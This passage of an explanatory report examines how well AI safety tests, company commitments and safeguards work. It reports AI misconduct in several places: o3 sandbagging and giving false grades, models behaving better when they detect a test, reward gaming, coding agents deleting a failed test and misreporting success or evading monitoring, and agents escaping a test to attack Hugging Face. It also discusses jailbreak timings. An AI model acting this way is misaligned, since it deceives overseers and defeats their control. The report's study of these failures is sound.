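The exact correlations are now mostly of historical interest because the most capable chat models in the study, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are far behind current ones. The broader finding is still cited, sometimes without its qualifications. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites it as showing that safety scores correlate strongly with capability, although only about half the benchmarks showed this.

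*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It grouped benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal, and compared how they ranked the models. Rankings from safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. They would agree much better if all safety benchmarks were really capability tests. More likely, researchers mean different things by a word like "bias", so a good score on one bias test may not carry over to another.

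Desai and colleagues confirmed the problem with BBQ when they found that rankings of models by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. Even if the reported score is correct, it is weak evidence about the model's bias.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied safety tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, while AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the safest AgentHarm score of 18 models but was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's main score doesn't depend on whether the agent refused, so a model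 can score as safe just by being bad at the task.

R-Judge has a different fault. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested. R-Judge's correlation with capability also depends on the scoring method. A score that weights safe and unsafe records equally had a correlation of 0.71 with a well-known knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they compared 18. Correlations based on a handful of models are likely to change like this as more are added.

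### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make even a well-designed benchmark misleading. The best-known example comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. They tried to train two OpenAI models out of covert behaviour, such as hiding or distorting relevant information, by teaching them to reason about written rules against it before acting. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

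In tests, covert actions fell by about 97% after the training. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it accounted for part of the fall. The training may have worked well, but we can't tell how well from the test results alone.

In one of Apollo's tests, o3 had to grade a transcript in which it had deliberately underperformed on an earlier test, a practice called *sandbagging*. It read in its instructions that the model would not be deployed if anyone discovered the sandbagging. Sometimes o3 graded the transcript honestly only because it correctly worked out that the situation was a test of its alignment. Someone who looked only at the grades would count these answers as evidence of honesty. In rare cases, o3 believed an assurance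 that nobody could check its reasoning, and then deliberately gave a false grade.

Anthropic tried to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by altering the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic's researchers found features (patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5) that had grown stronger during alignment training. When they suppressed one associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on its suspicion that it was being tested. Suppressing a feature can have side effects, though, so the result doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in normal use.

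Other companies' models can also detect safety tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research had found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Test detection matters for claims about what models can't do, as well as how they behave. Kumari reported Anthropic's warning that a model could deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. A low score would then be no evidence that the model lacked the ability being tested.

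Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI test and in similar situations in real use. The test checks whether an agent heeds warnings it encounters while working, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

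Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation is how the models interpreted the test's purpose. When a model correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. When the researchers varied the instructions, telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results a lot. They matched tests to real cases only approximately, and six models from one company can't establish a general rule. Still, the result means that nobody can correct a test score for awareness by assuming that awareness made the model behave better.

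*How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each generation of OpenAI's models is better at detecting tests. More capable models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI therefore warns that test results could overstate or understate how often a model will misbehave in use. Generations are also harder to compare, because a change in the score may come from a change in whether the models recognize the test.

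### Predicting behaviour in use

The obvious way to check a safety test is to see whether its predictions come true. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for four OpenAI models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. They cut off real conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counted replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After each release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

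In 13 comparable cases, the real rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, whose results the company publishes in system cards, did so in seven, which is about what chance would produce. These prompts may help show what a model does under pressure, but they are a poor guide to whether it will misbehave more or less often than the previous model.

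The simulation predicted actual rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce. They had fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the method after the release, so the predictions were not quite made in advance.

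The same grader produced the predictions and the real rates, so misbehaviour it can't recognise would be missing from both. The data also left out business customers and Codex. The researchers aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if these occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. A model could help with a serious attack far less often than that and still do enormous damage.

OpenAI reports another encouraging result from its work on models that run for a long time by themselves. It paused internal use of one such model after incidents, built tests from those incidents, and found that doing better on the tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the company's own account, but the approach makes sense, since a test based on a real failure at least concerns something that models do outside tests.

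Outside evaluators generally lack the real conversations needed for such checks, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of conversations gave weaker but still useful predictions. Outsiders can also measure behaviour in real use directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, from a public dataset and from the evaluator Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in also about 2%. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the tests had been converted. These rates may not hold for coding agents in general, because the sessions come from particular groups of users, but measuring them doesn't require a model to mistake a test for real work.

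### Do system cards support their conclusions?

A company may publish test scores in a system card without enough information to interpret them. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to look for signs that it recognised its tests. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the company found signs that this recognition had influenced a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

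Without such an estimate, a reader can learn very little from the 43%. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, none of them among the 43%. If recognising the test affected only harmless choices, the model would have misbehaved about 1% of the time anyway. If it prevented misbehaviour in all of the 43%, the rate without it would have been 44%. The model could be well aligned in either case, but the first would support that conclusion far better. cheema credits Anthropic for measuring awareness at all and for admitting that it lowers confidence in the results.

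A simple experiment can give a first estimate of how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But a company could run the same comparison on its own tests and publish both rates in the system card.

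## Do companies keep their safety promises?

A company can fail to do what it said it was doing, as Anthropic did when its weapons filters were off on contractors' platforms. It can also rewrite a promise before it is due, or word the promise so vaguely that nobody can tell whether it was kept. Rewriting a promise in time doesn't break it, and a vague promise may be impossible to break, but critics tend to call all three cases broken promises.

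ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, an undated list of alleged inconsistencies at Anthropic and OpenAI, does not separate broken promises from hypocrisy. In one entry, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports government testing, but the company lobbies against a testing proposal in California. Someone can favour testing in general and still oppose a particular proposal, so this is at most hypocrisy. According to another entry, Anthropic said it would not work to advance the state of the art, then released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and boasted that it outperformed competitors' models. That would be a broken promise if Anthropic made the commitment in those terms.

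### Sixteen companies and the White House

A fairer method is to take one set of promises and look for evidence on every part of it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did this for eight commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For each company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

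On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

| Commitment | One thing a company had to show | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | A watermark or similar label on images | 92% |
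| Report publicly on models | Published safety evaluations | 64% |
| Research risks to society | Steps to protect children | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | Non-public information given to the government | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them | Tests by outside experts | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | Support for education and training | 35% |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | Rewards that cover AI systems | 34% |
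| Protect model weights | A scheme to detect insider threats | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Protecting weights has the lowest average score in both Wang and colleagues' summary and their detailed results. The summary gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The detailed results give 23%, with 10 at zero, because Palantir has full marks there.

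The 92% for marking audio and images is too high, because half of the companies made no models that produce either and received all four points automatically. Apple earned only four points in the whole study. Without the automatic points, the share of indicators that companies met falls from 53% to about 50%.

### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, kept its promise without publishing the details, or published a document that the search missed. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to describe how they protect their weights, since the description would help a thief. The zeros therefore don't show that 10 or 11 companies left their weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each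 indicator on weights, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so others could probably say more than they do.

A point is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers relied on companies' own documents and did not check what the companies did. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

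For public reporting, a zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise, because a company that kept its promise to publish something should have left public evidence. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for publishing safety evaluations. The other 11 may not have released any models that required a report. The commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available, and those of September covered only models more powerful than the company's own best.

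Similar questions of scope come up when system cards are late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In both cases people were using a new model before they could read about its safety tests. Whether either company broke a promise, though, depends on what counts as a "release" or a "frontier model".

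Some of the White House commitments were too vague to test. For example, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without saying what that involved. Wang and colleagues chose to look for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection passed. A company that failed could reasonably reply that it had never promised anything so specific.

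A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed what a company did, because a company can get full credit for promising what it already does. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored better because their business practices were already closer to what the White House asked for. They recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell what the company would have done anyway.

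### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports the grades that seven outside experts gave nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, journalism and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C+ is worth 2.3.

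| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Preparation for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

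OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the report mistakenly gives it one in a single sentence.

These grades reflect how good the reviewers think a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. Mistral has published no safety framework, so it has fewer promises to break than Anthropic, but it came last. The institute also says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

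The institute is not a neutral judge either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The Future of Life Institute (2026) openly aims to put reputational pressure on companies. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company could keep every promise it had made and still lose marks on both. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. However, the institute does not seem to favour its supporters. Elon Musk supported it early on, according to Republic World's *AI Companies’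 Safety Practices Fail To Meet Global Standards, Study Shows* (2025), and his company xAI got an F.

The reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not followed their own whistleblowing policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for instance, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it, so an outsider who read only the policy would have given Meta too much credit.

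Other assessments have focused on how companies manage risk. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported that SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, had found weak or very weak risk management at all 12 companies it assessed. Another study that year scored companies' safety frameworks against risk-management criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could follow one of these frameworks fully and still omit most of what the criteria call for, which would be a means–ends gap.

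### Promises rewritten before they applied

When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped the implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risk acceptably low. According to one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, and even that depends on its competitors. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

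Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. Karnofsky objected that the pledge was unrealistic and had pressured staff to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities.

The first argument is that the promise was meant to lower risk, and keeping it might not do so if a pause would merely hand the lead to a less careful company. But Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote the original policy, so it could have foreseen this problem. People who trusted the pledge had no reason to think that it depended on what other companies did.

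Anthropic had not announced that any model met the old conditions for a pause, so the public record suggests it rewrote the promise before the promise applied. But outsiders can't be sure, because Anthropic itself decided whether the conditions were met, under the pressure that Karnofsky describes. Nine months after the change, Anthropic delayed training its newest model even without the pledge.

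In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

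The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks throughout the industry. OpenAI's clause is ten months older than that retreat, so Anthropic can't have started the problem, though it may have made it worse.

Clauses like OpenAI's can let one company's carelessness weaken safeguards at others. Suppose five companies each promise strict safeguards unless a competitor drops them. If one company breaks its promise, the other four can relax their safeguards and still truthfully say they kept their word. The marginal risk from each company could then be small while the risk from the whole industry grew.

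Companies have also used revisions to add protections. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models it uses only internally. Meta described in more detail how its models might cause harm. To judge a revision, a reader has to compare the old and new versions clause by clause.

### When breaking a promise breaks the law

A company that departed from its safety framework used to risk only embarrassment. That changed in California in January 2026, when a law called SB 53 took effect. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. In 2025, Google published a system card three weeks after releasing the model,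 and a delay like that could now put a company in breach of the law.

SB 53 lets companies weaken their frameworks. After an important change, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently apply weaker rules for a month before the public knew about them. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law required it only to publish and justify the change.

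The first public complaint came within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of departing from its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the first model it had treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards for such models against behaviour like deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

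OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. A lawyer at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release.

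Even under OpenAI's interpretation, its compliance is hard to check. The company has said it has no definitive way to measure whether a model can work independently for long periods, so it used substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That makes OpenAI's conclusion doubtful, but it doesn't prove the company broke the law. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

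The dispute suggests that SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, unless lawmakers also say how specific a safety plan must be. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want companies to set measurable thresholds, but a prosecutor could more easily prove that a company broke a promise like "we will add safeguard X at level Y" than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The founder of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor, because companies choose their own safety plan and can change it.

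The Hugging Face attack also fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but now wanted California to go further.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses the company of failing to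 follow its internal policies. If a court accepts these allegations, OpenAI's statements about its testing were false, whatever its published framework required.

The complaint says OpenAI admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the claims. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

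The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that each of the two named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state also wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and order changes in how OpenAI operates, either of which could cost the company far more.

The case could also produce better evidence than any scorecard. If it goes ahead, a judge could order OpenAI to hand over the internal policies and monitoring records that would show whether the company did what it said. Lawyers in the California Attorney General's Office complain that OpenAI answered their subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

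## How much do safeguards reduce misuse and harm to users?

A company can keep every promise about its safeguards and still prevent little harm, either because the safeguards are weak or because people find what they want elsewhere. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model replies, and watch for signs of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger protections to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

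### Blocked requests and false alarms

The simplest measure of a filter is the share of harmful requests it blocks. This means little without the share of harmless requests it blocks by mistake, because a filter that blocked every request would score 100%.

A filter's mistakes matter most when harmful or worrying messages are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a filter that recognised 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 450 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be right. OpenAI accepts that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. A false alarm does little damage if the model only replies more carefully, but a company that cut off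 every flagged user would lose a lot of customers.

Companies can also measure whether safeguards make ordinary replies worse for users. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. In internal tests of everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

Several safeguards together should do better than one. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past them all. But attackers can design an attack to break each layer, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this worked. In the worst case, whatever beats the first layer also beats the other two, and the system still misses one attack in ten. A company that tests its layers separately and multiplies their miss rates may therefore greatly overstate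 its protection.

### Hours to a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a jailbreak that works across many kinds of harmful request. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from the older system and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to get it from the newer one. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's filters and OpenAI's safety training.

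The UK government wrote that "huge strides are being made" when it announced these results. That is a fair description of protection against biological misuse in the best-defended systems. But the institute compared only one pair of unnamed systems, so the 40-fold difference does not establish a trend, and some other recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. Protection also varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a researcher from the institute described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

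The institute has found such a jailbreak in every system it has tested, and the answers it then gets are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. So the safeguards make misuse slower and harder, but don't prevent it. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack. But the 10-minute attack was quick because the weakness was already public. Once somebody has spent 7 hours finding a jailbreak, others can copy it until the company fixes the problem. The time a company takes to fix a jailbreak may therefore matter as much as the time needed to find one, but the institute's figures don't include repair times.

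Resistance to jailbreaks also seems to depend little on a model's general ability, as Ren and colleagues' results had suggested. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

### From blocked requests to prevented harm

The harm that a safeguard prevents depends on the number of attempts, how much the model would have helped, and whether people can use another model instead. In an invented example, a thousand people attempt a crime, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding without AI. A safeguard stops 90% of them from getting a model's help, and the table shows how many would then succeed.

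| | Help raises the chance to 1.4% | Help raises the chance to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 14 | 100 |
| Safeguard, and no other model is available | 10.4 | 19 |
| Safeguard, but half of those blocked use another model | 12.2 | 59.5 |

The safeguard blocks 90% of people in every case, but the reduction in successful crimes ranges from 13% to 81%. The UK AI Security Institute warns that whether a model answers a request may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

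The most obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. They can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded. The institute cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model may therefore keep a given ability away from criminals for less than a year.

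A delay can still give governments and others time to prepare defences, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". Each generation of closed models also brings abilities that open models don't yet have, so good safeguards could keep the most dangerous abilities at any given time out of reach. Safeguards do much less against crimes for which older models are good enough. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A stricter filter on a closed image generator will do little about offenders who already use open ones.

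Developers of open models can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues consider this more robust than trying to make a model forget the material afterwards. It seems to work better against complex tasks such as weapon development than against simple ones such as writing offensive text, and developers struggle to find every harmful document in such large datasets. Overall, Bengio and colleagues call the protections for open models immature.

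### Does AI help novices in a laboratory?

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets to use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial on laboratory biology. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

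The main test was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that AI could still have helped. The 95% confidence interval for AI users' chance of success, relative to the others', runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times.

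Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main test they had registered in advance.

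Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to find it less useful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong.

The companies had switched off their safety filters for the trial, so it did not test safeguards, but it gives some idea of how much filters on those models could have achieved. If AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, blocking it completely would reduce their successes by about 30%. At the top of the plausible range, the reduction would be about 62%. These figures apply to novices doing separate laboratory tasks, not to trained scientists or to anyone planning an attack, who would also have to obtain materials and equip a laboratory.

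The results also don't show how much AI helps now. Most participants' AI help came from models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old, and GPT-5 arrived only in the final weeks. People have had more practice with AI since then, and newer tools can do some of the sequence analysis that the models got wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

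Earlier written tests had more worrying results. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The institute also reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who used AI more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern for growing cells, and if the pattern does exist, the reason may just be that determined people ask more questions.

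### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Harm to ordinary users should be easier to measure, because many more people are at risk. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated the default ChatGPT model to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Later that month it announced that poor responses had fallen by 65% to 80% compared with the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August. OpenAI counted a response as poor if it did not fully comply with the company's own written guides to good and bad behaviour.

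OpenAI estimated the headline figures from real conversations. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, and ran an automatic test on over 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic. The table shows how much poor responses fell on each measure. The reductions for the automatic test are calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

| Topic | Real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automatic test, compared with the previous GPT-5 |
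|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 94% |

All nine figures point to an improvement, which is better evidence than any one of them alone. But the clinicians found the smallest falls, and they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. They also compared against the older GPT-4o, while the other columns used August's GPT-5 as the baseline. If August's GPT-5 handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o, part of the improvement in the other columns came from OpenAI reversing a decline it had introduced.

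OpenAI's announcement also leaves out how often the model responds badly in real conversations, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. The relevant conversations are hard to find, so the estimates depend on how well OpenAI's own tools detect them. These measures all cover the model's replies, not what happened to the people who read them.

### What outsiders found in 2025

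One independent test suggests that GPT-5 did start out worse than GPT-4o. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, gave both models 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 replies and GPT-4o in 52, according to the news site Futurism. For example, GPT-5 agreed to write a fictional suicide note to parents, which GPT-4o had refused to do.

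OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect its early October update. If that is correct, the result doesn't contradict the company's claim that the update improved August's model. The gap between the models could also be due to chance. If we treat the replies as independent, two equally safe models would differ by 11 or more about 16% of the time.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses media and technology for children, also found in October 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards had improved, but it still rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers (Common Sense Media, 2025). In November, its report *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better than before. But they did badly with anxiety, depression, ADHD, eating disorders, mania and psychosis, which Common Sense Media says together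 affect about 20% of young people.

OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, while Harrison Dupré reported in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* that the November assessment found performance "degraded dramatically" in them. OpenAI's published example tested whether the model gave instructions for suicide or self-harm. The outside testers wanted chatbots to notice warning signs for many conditions, and they combined results from four companies. The two results may both be accurate, because a chatbot could refuse every request for instructions and still miss most of the warning signs.

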